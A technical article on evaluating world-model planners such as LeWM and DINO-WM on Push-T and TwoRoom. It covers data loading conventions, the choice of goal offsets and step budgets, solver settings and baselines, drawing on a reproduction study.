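In the Push-T experiments, Maes and colleagues trained every method on the expert dataset released with DINO-WM, so a gap in success rates cannot be due to one method having better training data.

Even when the methods share trajectories, DINO-WM's pretrained encoder benefits from images that LeWM and PLDM never saw. Maes and colleagues also took each method's training settings from its original paper, so the methods may have had different amounts of tuning and computation.

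The choice of dataset can also favour one type of method. Behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded actions, works well when an expert made the recordings, but it would learn little of use from recordings of a random policy. A world model can learn from random actions too, because training it only requires a record of what each action did. A comparison on expert data alone therefore can't show which method makes better use of recordings in general.

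Two programs can also extract different inputs from the same recordings, either because their copies differ or because their loaders follow different conventions.

### Separate frames, video and columns

During training, the loader reads runs of consecutive frames and their actions from random places in the dataset. Storing each frame as a separate image file makes it easy to jump to any place, but the loader then has to open and decode many small files. Separate files also waste disk space because neighbouring frames repeat most of their content.

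Compressed video removes most of that repetition by encoding changes between frames. Access is slower, because the decoder may have to decode earlier frames to reconstruct a later one. A columnar format stores each kind of data, such as frames or actions, in its own column and marks each row with its episode and step. The loader can fetch the rows for one clip and skip the columns it does not need. Packing episodes together also reduces the number of files to open. Hugging Face's *LeRobotDataset v3.0*, a format for robot recordings, puts many episodes in each file, whereas the previous version used one file per episode.

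In February 2026, Maes and colleagues saved datasets by default in HDF5, a general format that holds large arrays in a single file. By May they had switched to Lance, a columnar format, and published these loading speeds for a Push-T dataset, in samples per second:

| Format | Local disk, no caching | Remote storage, no caching | Remote storage, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lance | 4,815 | 3,184 | 3,253 |
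| HDF5 | 1,416 | 9 | 757 |
| Video | 1,331 | – | – |

At these speeds, loading 7.8 million clips, about as many as one of Singh's ten-epoch runs used, would take 27 minutes with Lance on a local disk and an hour and a half with HDF5. With remote HDF5 and no caching, it would take ten days. Caching cuts Lance's lead on remote storage from about 350-fold to about fourfold, so the figure of 9 clips per second mostly reflects a setup that nobody should use. Faster loading stops speeding up training once the loader supplies clips faster than the graphics processor can train on them.

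Ayush Chaurasia, a co-author of the paper, works at LanceDB, the company behind Lance, so an independent benchmark would be useful. LanceDB cites storage figures from the project, whose benchmark dataset takes up 43.12 GB in HDF5, 13.31 GB in Lance and 0.5 GB as video. Some of Lance's saving over HDF5 may come from image compression rather than the columnar layout. According to stable-worldmodel, its Lance writer stores frames as JPEGs, while its HDF5 writer stores raw pixel values.

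Loading speed affects how long an experiment takes, but it makes a comparison unfair only if methods get equal training time rather than equal numbers of updates. Differences in content between copies of a dataset are a threat to validity. JPEG and ordinary video compression discard some detail, so converting a dataset from HDF5 to Lance or video changes its pixels. A model that trains on one copy and takes its goal images from another faces a small, unplanned distribution shift. The effect may be negligible, but the evaluator can avoid it by giving every method the same copy. To check that a converted copy is faithful, the evaluator has to compare the decoded frames and actions, because conversion changes the file's checksum even when the content is preserved.

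### Four conventions missing from LeWM's configuration files

Even with identical files, two research groups can train on different inputs. When Singh first rebuilt LeWM from its released configuration, the training loss stopped improving almost immediately. The cause was a set of four conventions in the code that prepares the data:

1. **Dense action gathering.** LeWM uses every fifth frame, a spacing that researchers call a frameskip of five. The agent takes five actions between two such frames, and LeWM's code keeps all of them. In TwoRoom each action has two numbers, so the predictor receives ten. Singh's loader kept one action in five.
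2. **Action-encoder width.** The layer that takes in the actions must therefore accept ten numbers. LeWM's training script calculates this width from the frameskip and the size of an action. Singh's layer accepted two.
3. **Image normalisation.** LeWM's code adjusts each colour channel by the average and spread of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Singh only divided the pixel values by 255.
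4. **Action z-scoring.** For each dimension of the action, the code subtracts the dataset's average and divides by its standard deviation, after dropping rows with missing values. Singh used the raw actions.

Singh writes that none of the four conventions appears in any released configuration file, but also notes in the audit that the file released with the weights records a width of ten. A reader would still have to work out that ten means five actions of two numbers each. The stable-worldmodel tutorial documents at least one of the conventions, that a frameskip leaves the actions dense, but someone working only from LeWM's paper and configuration files could easily miss it.

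### One action in five

Suppose an agent moves one unit per step and takes five steps: right, right, up, up, up. It ends two units to the right and three units up, 3.6 units from where it started. A loader that keeps only the first action passes on "right". Repeating that action for five steps would put the agent five units to the right of its start and 4.2 units from its true position, an error larger than the agent's actual displacement.

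Singh measured a median error of 25.59 units on the TwoRoom recordings, nearly twice the 13.3 units the agent typically moved between frames. An error this large suggests that Singh also treated the single action as held for all five steps.

A trained predictor can learn the average movement that follows "right" in the data, so the error of 25.59 units somewhat overstates the harm. But the predictor cannot recover the four missing actions. If the five actions were independent and equally variable, the remaining one would explain only a fifth of the variance in the agent's movement. Successive actions in real recordings are often similar, in which case less information would be lost.

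Singh then trained two models that differed only in the four corrections, with the same data, seed and learning rate. Without the corrections, the training loss reached about 0.30 during the first pass through the data and stayed there for ten passes. With them, it fell on every pass, from 0.0412 to 0.0146. The held-out loss was 0.3064 without the corrections and 0.0086 with them, a 36-fold difference. (Both figures come from after Singh's repair of the normalisation statistics.)

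The average spread of the latent states was almost the same, 1.004 without the corrections and 1.009 with them, so a change in latent scale can't explain the improvement.

The experiment doesn't show how much each correction contributed, because Singh made all four at once. Removing only the action z-scoring from the corrected model raised its one-step error from 0.116 to 0.337 times that of a frozen world. To apply averages for two numbers to a list of ten, Singh repeated them five times, but warns that the results would change if LeWM's code does something else. The experiment shows that the corrections together improved prediction, but not how they affected planning, because the uncorrected model in this pair has no valid planning result.

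### Checks that catch reading faults

A common check on a world model, a linear readout of the agent's position from the latent state, would not have revealed any of this. Its $R^2$ was 0.9977 without the corrections and 0.9971 with them. The encoder captured the agent's position in both cases, and the faulty loader mainly harmed the predictor's predictions of where the agent would go next.

An evaluator can check that the store matches the simulator by re-rendering and replaying the recordings. Re-rendering means setting the simulator to a recorded state, drawing the scene and comparing it with the recorded frame. Replaying means starting from a recorded state, applying the recorded actions and comparing the resulting states with the recorded ones. In TwoRoom, Singh found a pixel error of 0.00 and a replay error of 0.000 after both one step and forty. If the store keeps frames as JPEGs,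 even a perfect renderer will show a small pixel error, so the evaluator needs to know how much error compression alone causes.

Singh also passed the recorded and re-rendered frames through the encoder. The median distance between the two versions of a frame was 0.01, compared with 2.43 between a recorded frame and its nearest neighbour in the data. Singh's evaluation script now reports no success rate if the distance exceeds 1.0. Singh added this rule after testing planning for three training runs in a 32-pixel imitation of TwoRoom that looked almost identical to the real one. The imitation's frames were a median of 61.03 from the nearest real frame in latent space, so none of the planning results from it were usable.

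Replaying takes actions straight from the store, so it would not have exposed the one-in-five fault, which was in the training loader. The loader's output needs its own test. In TwoRoom, the agent's displacement between two frames equals its speed times the sum of the actions in between. Asserting this takes one line of code, and Singh's original loader would have failed immediately. A check on the array's shape would have missed the fault, since the array had the right number of dimensions and plausible values. The assertion has to use raw actions; one of Singh's checks raised a false alarm because it used normalised ones.

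Push-T has no such simple formula, because the block moves only when something pushes it. An evaluator can instead take a clip from the loader, undo the normalisation, run its actions in the simulator and compare the final state with the recorded one.

Each of the TwoRoom dataset's 10,000 episodes ends with a missing action, recorded as NaN ("not a number"), because no action follows the last frame. Singh's original loader happened to skip these NaNs because it read only one action in five. The corrected loader read every action, so without a fix the NaNs would have spread into the training updates from the first affected batch. A loader should leave these rows out of the averages and avoid any clip that needs the missing action.

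These tests can only find faults that someone thought to look for, but an audit against the source code can find others. Singh twice compared the new pipeline with LeWM's configuration files and both times concluded that they matched. The later audit compared 40 elements with the source code and found that 24 matched exactly. Reading the code revealed three of the four missing conventions, and the fourth was discovered because LeWM's released weights behaved badly in Singh's pipeline.

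A wrong convention can still pass every automatic check. On Singh's first attempt to plan with the released weights, the actions had the wrong scale and the agent reached 46 percent of the goals, compared with 84 percent after the correction. The run finished without errors, and the random-action baseline gave its usual result. Singh noticed the problem from how episodes succeeded and failed. Successful episodes took a median of only 5 steps, compared with 21 for Singh's own model, and 22 of the 27 failures ended farther from the goal than they started. The agent was overshooting, as it would if the model underestimated how far each action moves it.

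The evaluator should also plot the episode lengths before choosing goals, because an episode's length limits how far ahead of the start a goal can be. In the TwoRoom dataset, 3,944 episodes ended because the agent reached its target, and the other 6,056 ran to the 101-frame limit.

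## Choosing starts, goals and step budgets

A success rate depends on the tasks used to measure it. For a planner given a goal image, a task consists of a start, a goal, a step limit and a rule for deciding whether the agent has reached the goal. Changing these can affect the success rate more than changing the world model does, so the evaluator should fix them before running any planner.

### Two ways to set a task

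In the episodic protocol, the environment's own randomiser sets a new start and goal at each reset. The evaluator chooses only the number of episodes and a seed.

In the dataset-driven protocol, the start and the goal come from the same recorded trajectory, with frames $o_0, \dots, o_T$. The evaluator picks a start step $t$ and a goal offset $\Delta$, resets the simulator to the state recorded at step $t$, and gives the planner $o_{t+\Delta}$ as its goal image. The agent then has a budget of $B$ environment steps to reach the goal. The Push-T experiments used $\Delta = 25$ and $B = 50$.

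The episodic protocol can include goals unlike anything in the recordings, and it suits benchmarks that generate a new layout for each episode. But the environment may produce a goal that the agent cannot reach in time or has already reached. The dataset-driven protocol only uses goals that the collecting policy visited, but it lets the evaluator vary the offset and the source of the trajectories independently.

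Readers cannot infer the evaluation protocol from a method's name. In February 2026, Maes and colleagues gave PLDM as an example of episodic evaluation, but in May a paper by Maes and colleagues listed it under the dataset-driven protocol.

The May paper also suggests using the gap between a planner's two success rates as a rough measure of how much it relies on behaviour covered by the recordings. The gap is hard to interpret unless the two sets of tasks are equally difficult. If goals set by the environment are three times as far away as goals taken from the recordings, the planner may do worse on them just because of the distance.

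### What a recorded goal guarantees

The recording contains $\Delta$ actions that took the agent from $o_t$ to $o_{t+\Delta}$, so at least one route exists. Maes and colleagues therefore argue that a failure is due to the planning or the model, not an impossible task. This is right if the step budget is at least $\Delta$, the simulator restores the whole state (including velocities), and the actions have the same effects as in the recording.

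In the February paper, Maes and colleagues make the stronger claim that the protocol guarantees the goal can be reached within a given step budget. That claim fails when the budget is shorter than the recorded route. With a goal offset of 100 steps and a budget of 50, the recording shows only that 100 steps are enough. Evaluators would still need to check whether the goal can be reached in 50.

Changing the physics can also remove the guarantee that the goal is reachable within the step budget. Suppose the agent covered 75 units in 25 steps by moving at its top speed of 3 units per step. If the evaluator increases the damping until the top speed is 1 unit per step, the same trip takes 75 steps, and no planner can finish it within a budget of 50. We would then learn nothing about the world model from a success rate of zero. Making the agent larger can also rule out the recorded route, since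 the agent may no longer fit through the door, but changing the background colour does not affect the route.

The task can also be easy despite the guarantee. In Push-T, for example, if the agent does not touch the block between the two frames, the block starts where the goal image shows it.

### The dispute over TwoRoom

According to Singh, the appendix of LeWM's paper evaluates the model on TwoRoom with the goal set 100 steps ahead and a budget of 150 steps, while the released configuration sets the goal 25 steps ahead with a budget of 50. Singh ran the released weights under both settings, then used each episode's recorded target as the goal. This target is the position the data-collecting policy was trying to reach.

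| Goal | Step budget | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Frame 25 steps after the start | 50 | 42 of 50 (84%) |
| Frame 100 steps after the start | 50 | 6 of 50 (12%) |
| Frame 100 steps after the start | 150 | 7 of 50 (14%) |
| Recorded target, only episodes that the collecting policy solved | 150 | 7 of 50 (14%) |
| Recorded target, all episodes | 150 | 4 of 50 (8%) |

Only the released configuration gives a result close to the published figure of about 87 percent, so it probably produced that figure. Singh wrote to the corresponding author on 31 July 2026 to ask whether it did, but had received no reply when the reproduction was submitted.

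The top and bottom rows of the table use the same fifty episodes and the same weights. In 39 episodes the agent reached the offset-25 goal but not the recorded target, and in one episode the reverse happened. The step budget changed along with the goal, although Singh sometimes describes the goal as the only change. The budget was three times as large for the recorded targets, which should have helped the agent reach them.

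The biggest change was probably the distance to the goal. The offset-25 goals were 46 units away on average, while the recorded targets were about 136 units away in an arena roughly 192 units across. The agent finished an average of 25 units from the offset-25 goals but 133 units from the recorded targets, almost no closer than it started. In 29 of the 50 episodes with recorded targets, it ended farther from the target than it started.

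The bottom row is also close to the episodic protocol, because the agent faces the task that the environment originally set for the policy that collected the data. The same weights can therefore look excellent under one protocol and nearly useless under the other. In the LeWorldModel paper, Maes and colleagues list short planning horizons as a limitation, but a reader who sees only the 87 percent cannot tell how much that limitation matters here.

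### What the episode lengths explain

TwoRoom episodes stop at 101 frames, so a goal exactly 100 steps after the start must be the last frame of a full-length episode, and the start must be the first. Only the 6,056 episodes that ran to the limit qualify. Under the appendix's instructions, the evaluator samples the start from within the trajectory, but at this offset each qualifying episode has only one possible start. At an offset of 25, the possible starts span 66 frames in an average episode.

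These episodes are an unusual sample. The collecting policy solved only 91 of them, or 1.5 percent, and on average it finished 73 units from its target. It solved all of the shorter episodes, but those end too soon to supply a goal at this offset.

Singh concludes that the low scores at offset 100 are a property of the dataset and not of the planner. The episode lengths do show that nobody can follow the appendix as written, but they don't explain why the planner fails. An offset-100 goal is the place where the agent was at the last frame, not the target it had failed to reach, so the collecting policy did get there. (Singh confuses the two at one point, describing these goals as positions that the policy had not reached.)

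Other results from the reproduction show that such goals are reachable. A simple program that knew the agent's true position and steered it through the door reached all 220 of the offset-100 goals that Singh gave it. One of Singh's checkpoints reached 80 percent of a set of goals, while the released weights reached 14 percent of the same goals. When Singh kept only the episodes that the collecting policy had solved, the released weights still reached only 14 percent of the recorded targets. The latent distance, which stops growing far from the goal, therefore explains the released weights' failures better than the choice of episodes does.

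The offset in the appendix could also be a maximum, which is how Maes and colleagues describe it in the February paper. A limit of 100 would then allow any goal up to 100 steps away, so all 10,000 episodes would qualify and most goals would be closer than that. Singh mentions this reading but did not test it.

It probably would not reproduce the 87 percent either. If every offset up to 100 is equally likely, and success falls linearly from 100 percent at offset 0 to 84 percent at offset 25 and then to 14 percent at offset 100, the average is about 60 percent. This estimate is rough because the real curve may have a different shape. In the May paper, Maes and colleagues define the goal as the frame exactly $\Delta$ steps after the start, which supports the exact reading.

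### Why an unlimited budget is a different measurement

Let $S(B)$ be the share of episodes in which the agent reaches its goal within $B$ steps. If the planner acts the same way whatever the budget, $S(B)$ never falls as $B$ grows. A success rate reported without its budget is incomplete because it could be any point on this curve.

The published DINO-WM scores on Push-T use different step budgets. Zhou and colleagues reported 90 percent, in an evaluation that, according to Maes and colleagues, had an unlimited planning budget. Maes and colleagues allowed 50 steps in their own reproduction, which reached 94 percent. The original score therefore estimates $S(\infty)$, and the reproduction's score estimates $S(50)$.

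For the same planner on the same tasks, $S(50)$ cannot be higher than $S(\infty)$, so the higher score must come from something else, such as different weights, different episodes or chance. The original test had 50 episodes, so a difference of four percentage points amounts to two episodes, and the two results are compatible. But they do not show that the original planner would have reached 90 percent of its goals in 50 steps.

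The two budgets also test different abilities. The Push-T agent can carry out one full plan and one correction in 50 steps. With no limit, it can keep replanning until it succeeds, which hides slow progress and repeated mistakes. Even an agent that acts at random would eventually reach most goals in a small closed arena if it had unlimited steps.

Maes and colleagues describe 50 steps as twice the minimum needed to succeed, but 25 steps is the length of a route known to work, and a shorter one may exist. Zhou and colleagues say only that they sampled Push-T goals to be feasible within 25 steps. Some episodes may therefore leave the agent many more spare steps than others.

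A sensible default is to make the budget a fixed multiple of the offset, so that distant goals don't get less spare time than near ones. The multiple is 2 in LeWM's released configuration and 1.5 in its appendix. With an offset of 100 and a budget of 50, the multiple is only 0.5, so a low score could be due to lack of time. Evaluators can address this by running each episode once with the largest practical budget and recording the step at which the agent first succeeds. This gives the success rate at every budget up to that maximum.

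### Random actions, doing nothing and an oracle

Three controls show how much planning could improve results on a set of tasks. Each should use the same starts, goals, step budget and success rule as the planner.

The random-action control estimates how often an agent would reach the goals by accident. If random actions reach a share $r$ of the goals and the planner reaches a share $s$, a rough estimate of the planner's success on the remaining goals is

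$$k = \frac{s - r}{1 - r}.$$

For LeWM's released weights on TwoRoom at offset 25, $s$ is 0.84 and $r$ is 0.18, so $k$ is 0.80. If random actions had reached 70 percent of the goals, the same 84 percent would give a $k$ of 0.47. If they had reached 84 percent, the result would provide no evidence of useful planning. Easy goals also shrink the gap between the scores of good and poor planners, so two very different world models can get similar scores.

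The formula assumes that the planner reaches every goal that random actions reach. This may be false, so the evaluator should also compare the planner with random actions on each episode. Random actions take little compute, and repeating them with many seeds shows which goals are easy. A random score of zero is less informative, because both moderately hard and very hard goals can produce it.

The do-nothing control shows how many goals the agent has already met or will meet without acting. Singh reports one result two ways, for all 50 episodes and for the 48 "non-trivial" ones, which suggests that the agent started within the success distance in the other two. The control is especially useful when Push-T goals come from a random policy, since that policy may rarely have touched the block. Doing nothing could then beat random actions, which might knock the block out of place.

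To implement doing nothing, the evaluator should send whatever command keeps the agent still, which may not be zero, and check that the agent doesn't move. When the data pipeline has normalised the actions, an input of zero means the dataset's average action, which may move the agent. In an environment where each action is a target position, a raw zero can send the agent to the edge of the arena.

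An oracle is a controller that uses information the planner lacks, such as the agent's true position, to find out which goals are reachable within the budget. Singh's door-steering program is an example. Push-T has no equally simple rule, but in any dataset-driven task, the replay of recorded actions from $o_t$ that checks the simulator is also an oracle that is easy to run. Under unchanged conditions, the replay should reach every goal in $\Delta$ steps.

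After a change in friction, a successful replay proves that the goal is still reachable. If the replay fails, other actions might still work, so the evaluator needs a stronger oracle, such as a search that tries actions in the changed simulator. If this oracle reaches only 60 percent of the goals, a planner that reaches 45 percent is doing much better than its score suggests. The evaluator should publish both numbers and decide, before seeing the planner's results, whether to exclude any goals.

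### Setting the success threshold

In TwoRoom, the average starting distance from the goal at offset 25 is 46 units. With the threshold of 16 units, an agent starting at that distance has to get about 30 units closer to succeed. With a threshold of 40 units, it would have to get only 6 units closer, and random actions would succeed far more often.

The evaluator should fix the success threshold in advance, in physical units, based on what the task requires. The threshold should be small compared with the starting distance but larger than the oracle's final error. Latent distance would be a poor choice for the threshold because the solver already minimises it and its scale differs between models. Publishing the final physical distances as well lets readers see how many failures were near misses.

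The success rule should also specify whether the agent must stop at the goal or can pass through it, which matters for planners that overshoot. Push-T needs separate tolerances for the block's position and angle, and the rule should state whether the agent's position counts. The goal image shows both the agent and the block, so the planner's objective may depend on where the agent ends up even if the success rule does not.

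### Choosing several offsets

Testing at a single offset can give the wrong impression of a planner. In TwoRoom, the order of the models reverses between offsets 25 and 100. The evaluator should include at least one offset within the solver's horizon (25 environment steps in these experiments) and some well beyond it.

An episode with $n$ frames has $n - \Delta$ possible starts at offset $\Delta$. A full-length TwoRoom episode has 76 starts at offset 25, 51 at offset 50, 26 at offset 75 and one at offset 100. A 60-frame episode has 35 starts at offset 25, 10 at offset 50 and none at offsets 75 and 100. If the evaluator draws a new sample for each offset, the samples at longer offsets will contain more episodes in which the collecting policy struggled, so a fall in success could come from the change in episodes as well as the longer distance.

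To avoid this, the evaluator can pick episodes and start frames that allow the longest offset, then reuse them for every shorter offset. This leaves out episodes too short for the longest offset, so it is worth adding a separate result at the shortest offset, drawn from the whole dataset.

The offset measures time, and the agent may have wandered or stood still between the start and the goal, so it helps to report the distance to the goal too. At offset 25, Singh's corrected checkpoint failed on only three goals, which were 57, 72 and 97 units away, compared with a median of about 48. The average success rate can hide a weakness on distant goals even at a single offset.

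### Publishing the episode list

The episodes behind LeWM's 87 percent score on TwoRoom are unpublished. Singh had to draw a new set, always starting from the first frame, so could not compare results directly with that score. Comparing checkpoints on the new set was fairer.

A random seed is not enough to reproduce a selection of tasks, because the same seed can select different episodes if the dataset or sampling code changes. A task list should give the dataset version and, for each task, the episode number, start frame, goal frame, budget and any changed factor values. The evaluation function in stable-worldmodel accepts episode numbers and start steps, so anyone with the list can rerun the same tasks. It is best to publish the list before the first planning run, as Singh did for the 220 offset-100 tasks, so that nobody can choose episodes to suit the results.

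The software should write this list from the frames it actually used, not the requested settings. Some of Singh's evaluation reports printed default values instead of the real ones. Others correctly recorded a request to sample the start frame at offset 100, but the data allowed only one start frame at that offset.

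## Fixing the solver and choosing baselines

A planner's success rate depends on its solver as well as its world model. *Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained LeWM models on four tasks and ran the same weights with four solvers, each scoring 9,000 candidate action sequences per plan. The table gives the percentage of goals reached from 20 steps away, averaged over three training seeds with 100 episodes each.

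| Task | CEM | iCEM | MPPI | Predictive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 90 | 52 | 79 | 98 |
| Push-T | 96 | 80 | 84 | 79 |
| Cube | 80 | 65 | 64 | 68 |
| Reacher | 84 | 49 | 50 | 75 |

Cube is a task from the OGBench benchmark in which a robot arm moves a cube to a target position. In Reacher, a two-joint arm has to reach a target pose. iCEM is a version of CEM that samples smoother action sequences and carries some elites over to the next round. Predictive sampling draws all its candidates in one round and returns the best.

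On TwoRoom, success ranged from 52 to 98 percent when only the solver changed. If those two numbers had appeared in separate papers about different world models, most readers would have attributed the difference to the models.

### The settings to publish

Maes and colleagues list most of the solver settings for their Push-T experiments:

| Setting | Value on Push-T | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
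| Candidates per round | 300 | How many plans the solver compares at once |
| Rounds (iterations) | 30 | How long the search keeps narrowing |
| Elites | 30 | How quickly it narrows |
| Initial spread | 1 | How extreme the first candidates are |
| Horizon | 5 predictor steps | How far ahead the solver looks |
| Frameskip | 5 environment steps | How much time one predictor step covers |
| Steps executed before replanning | 25 | How often the agent can correct itself |
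| Warm start | Not stated | Whether a search begins from the previous plan |
| Cost | Final latent distance to the goal | Which plans count as good |

Several of these settings can only be interpreted alongside others. A horizon of five predictor steps covers 25 environment steps at a frameskip of five, but only five at a frameskip of one. An initial spread of 1 equals one standard deviation of the recorded actions if the solver works with normalised actions, but in raw units it could mean tiny movements or impossible ones. A warm start reuses the part of the last plan that the agent has not carried out, so there is nothing to reuse when the agent executes the whole plan, as it does on Push-T.

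The evaluator should also say whether the solver can vary the action within a predictor step. Singh's TwoRoom solver holds each action for five environment steps, so a full plan has ten free numbers instead of fifty. This makes the search easier but gives the predictor inputs unlike its training data. The one-step error of Singh's corrected checkpoint, as a fraction of the error from assuming the world doesn't change, rose from 0.068 with the recorded actions to 0.116 with constant actions that produced the same displacement.

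Two cost functions can lead to different plans even when the predictions are identical. LeWM's cost covers only the final predicted state, while the general formula in stable-worldmodel adds up a cost over every step. Suppose a TwoRoom agent can either go through the door, with distances to the goal of 5, 6, 4, 2 and 0 at successive steps, or press against the wall, with distances of 4, 3, 2, 2 and 2. The door route has the lower final-state cost (0 against 2), but the wall route has the lower summed cost (13 against 17) because the door route first leads away from the goal.

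LeWM's released configuration uses 30 rounds of CEM, but the appendix of its paper gives 10 for TwoRoom. Singh tested both settings with the released weights, and the agent reached 42 of 50 goals each time. The choice between them therefore made no difference to the success rate for this task and goal offset, though a harder task might need the extra rounds.

### What one plan costs

On Push-T, the solver rolls 300 candidates through five predictor steps in each of 30 rounds, for a total of 45,000 predictor steps per plan. The two plans in a 50-step episode therefore take at most 90,000. If the agent replanned after every five environment steps, the episode would need up to ten plans and 450,000 predictor steps, even though the budget would still be 50 environment steps.

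Capping environment steps does not keep wall-clock time comparable for planners in a simulator, because the simulator pauses while the solver searches. Two methods can both use 50 steps while one takes many times longer to choose them, as DINO-WM does compared with LeWM. This contradicts Maes and colleagues, who write that the cap keeps wall-clock time comparable even when one method computes more per step than another.

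Equalising computation can change the ranking. In the LeWorldModel paper, Maes and colleagues gave LeWM and DINO-WM the same number of floating-point operations for planning, and LeWM did much better on Cube. In the later stable-worldmodel paper, which does not equalise computation, DINO-WM leads on Cube, 86 percent to 72 percent. Computation may not be the only reason for the reversal, because LeWorldModel withheld the robot's readings of its own body from DINO-WM by default, and the two papers may have used different episodes and weights.

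Solvers that do the same amount of computation can also take different amounts of time. CEM has to finish one round before it can start the next, so thirty rounds of five predictor steps require 150 predictor calls in sequence, each on a batch of 300. Predictive sampling can score its 9,000 candidates in five calls, each on a batch of 9,000, so it could finish far sooner if the graphics processor has enough memory.

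A limit on environment steps is appropriate for measuring how well a system acts when its planning time is unlimited. To support a claim about efficiency, the evaluator should plot success against computation. For a robot that has to keep moving, the limit should be in seconds on named hardware. The evaluator can get all three measurements from the same set of runs by logging predictor calls and planning time and repeating the test with a few different numbers of candidates.

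### What CEM, MPPI and gradient search demand of a model

CEM needs only a cost for each candidate and uses it only for sorting, so the scale of the costs does not matter.

MPPI also needs only costs, but their size matters. It gives candidate $i$, with cost $C_i$, the weight

$$w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{C_i - C_{\min}}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $C_{\min}$ is the lowest cost and $\lambda$ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5, the best candidate costs 10 and another costs 15. The other candidate gets about 1/22,000 of the best one's weight. If a second world model gives costs a hundred times smaller, the gap is 0.05 and the other candidate gets 90 percent of the best one's weight. MPPI then nearly copies the best plan with the first model and averages good and bad plans with the second. Using the same temperature for every model is therefore not equal treatment,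 which is a good reason to prefer CEM when a comparison allows only one solver.

Gradient-based solvers have to differentiate the cost with respect to every action, back through each predictor step, so they don't work with most ordinary simulators or any world model whose code blocks gradients. The gradients also have to be informative. On TwoRoom, latent distance levels off far from the goal, so the gradients would be close to zero for distant goals. Each update takes a forward and a backward pass, which together use roughly three times the computation of a forward pass alone. The computation for 9,000 CEM candidates is therefore enough for about 3,000 gradient updates, such as 30 updates for each of 100 starting plans.

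GRASP, another gradient-based solver in stable-worldmodel, adjusts the intermediate latent states along with the actions and penalises mismatches between these states and the predictor's output. It can compute all the steps in parallel, which helps with long horizons. But it calls the predictor on intermediate states that may not correspond to any real image, so a predictor that is accurate on ordinary rollouts could be unreliable on them.

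### First candidates unlike the training data

CEM, MPPI and predictive sampling all draw their first candidates from a Gaussian, whereas recorded actions have structure. A walking robot, for example, coordinates its joints and adapts each step to its posture. A Gaussian candidate sends unrelated commands to the joints, so the model first has to predict the results of movements that were rare or absent in its training data.

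Couso Coddou and colleagues derived a limit on the damage. Let $q$ be the distribution of actions, or of codes that stand for actions, that the model saw in training from a given state. Let $\pi_0$ be the distribution of the solver's first candidates, $e$ the one-step prediction error and $B$ the largest value that $e$ can take. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{q}[e] + B\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0)}.$$

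KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The average error on the first candidates is at most the error on training actions plus a penalty for the mismatch between the two distributions. Once the divergence reaches 2, the penalty is at least $B$ and the inequality gives no useful bound.

The Skill-JEPA method reduces the mismatch by having the solver search over codes, called skills, instead of individual actions. A variational autoencoder compresses each group of four actions into one code, and training pushes the codes towards a standard Gaussian. The solver samples from that same Gaussian, and a decoder turns each code into actions that suit the current state. With CEM as the solver, Skill-JEPA raised average success across four tasks and three kinds of world model from 87 to 92 percent for goals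 20 steps away, and from 42 to 62 percent for goals 80 steps away. On a harder task, in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze, success on goals two cells away rose from 0.4 to 38 percent.

The smaller search space is unlikely to explain the improvement, even though the codes have half as many numbers as the actions they replace. In a control experiment with LeWM, Couso Coddou and colleagues trained an otherwise identical autoencoder without the push towards a Gaussian. The solver did no better with this autoencoder's codes than with raw actions on Cube, and clearly worse on the other three tasks.

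They also measured prediction error. The raw-action and skill models had similar errors on recorded actions. On the solver's first candidates, the raw-action model's error was several times larger than on the recordings, while the skill model's error grew less. The exception was Push-T, where the skill model was no more accurate beyond 40 steps. Success at 80 steps still rose from 6 to 33 percent, so better predictions cannot be the whole explanation. The decoder may also help by keeping the search close to useful behaviour in the recordings.

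The inequality covers only the first candidates and one prediction step. Later rounds can move the search away from the training data again. This may explain the results on TwoRoom at 80 steps, where predictive sampling over skills reached 94 percent of goals and CEM over the same skills reached 69 percent.

### One solver for every model, or one tuned for each

Using one solver with the same settings for every world model is the best way to isolate the model. A difference in success then has to come from the models, from how well each one suits the solver, or from chance. But suitability can decide the result. On Reacher at 80 steps, Couso Coddou and colleagues got 49 percent with skills and 32 percent with raw actions when MPPI did the search. With CEM they got 69 and 70 percent. An evaluator who had fixed MPPI would conclude that skills help on Reacher, and one who had fixed CEM would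 see no benefit. (MPPI's temperature was 0.5 in every run, so some of its gap may come from a temperature that suited one model better.)

Researchers often choose the fixed settings while developing one of the models they compare. On Push-T, Maes and colleagues ran every world-model planner with 300 candidates, 30 elites and 30 rounds, the same numbers as in LeWM's released configuration. Nobody chose these settings for PLDM or DINO-WM, though that doesn't mean they favoured LeWM.

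The alternative is to tune the solver separately for each model, with the same number of trials and the same compute limit. This compares whole systems, so it supports the claim that one planner beats another after a stated amount of tuning. It is weaker evidence about which world model is better, because a well-tuned solver can compensate for a weak model.

Tuning needs episodes separate from those used for the final test. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 settings that all have a true success rate of 70 percent, and tests each on a separate sample of 50 episodes. The best of them will score about 82 percent on average, by luck alone. Reporting that score would favor whichever system had more settings to try.

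Both comparisons are worth publishing. The fixed-solver result supports a claim about the world models under that solver, and the tuned result supports a claim about the complete planners. If both rank the systems in the same order, readers can be more confident that the choice of solver did not determine the ranking. If the order changes, the ranking depends on the solver.

### Baselines and what they rule out

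A baseline is useful if it can rule out a specific explanation for the planner's score.

Running a policy without a world model tests whether the task needs planning. Goal-conditioned behavioural cloning (GCBC), for example, trains a network to output the recorded action when given the current image and the goal image. If GCBC reaches as many goals as the planner, the planner's success is not evidence that its predictions helped.

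Using the true simulator as the model, as in the IMWM experiments, tests whether the predictor's errors cause the planner's failures. If the planner still fails with the same solver and latent cost, those errors cannot be the reason. On Push-T, 9,000 candidates of 25 steps each would take 225,000 simulator steps and 9,000 rendered images per plan, so an evaluator may be able to run only a few episodes. Singh's door-steering program takes much less computation, but it shows only that the goals are reachable, not that CEM would find actions that reach them.

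The prediction that nothing moves is already a baseline for prediction error, and it can also replace the predictor inside a planner. All candidate plans then rank equally, so CEM chooses its elites arbitrarily. With 30 elites, each round shifts the average plan in a random direction by about $1/\sqrt{30}$ of the spread. Over 30 rounds these shifts add up to roughly one full spread, so the solver returns a plan about as random as its first candidates. This planner should score about as well as random actions. If it does much better, something other than the world model is helping it.

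### Running released weights through a new harness

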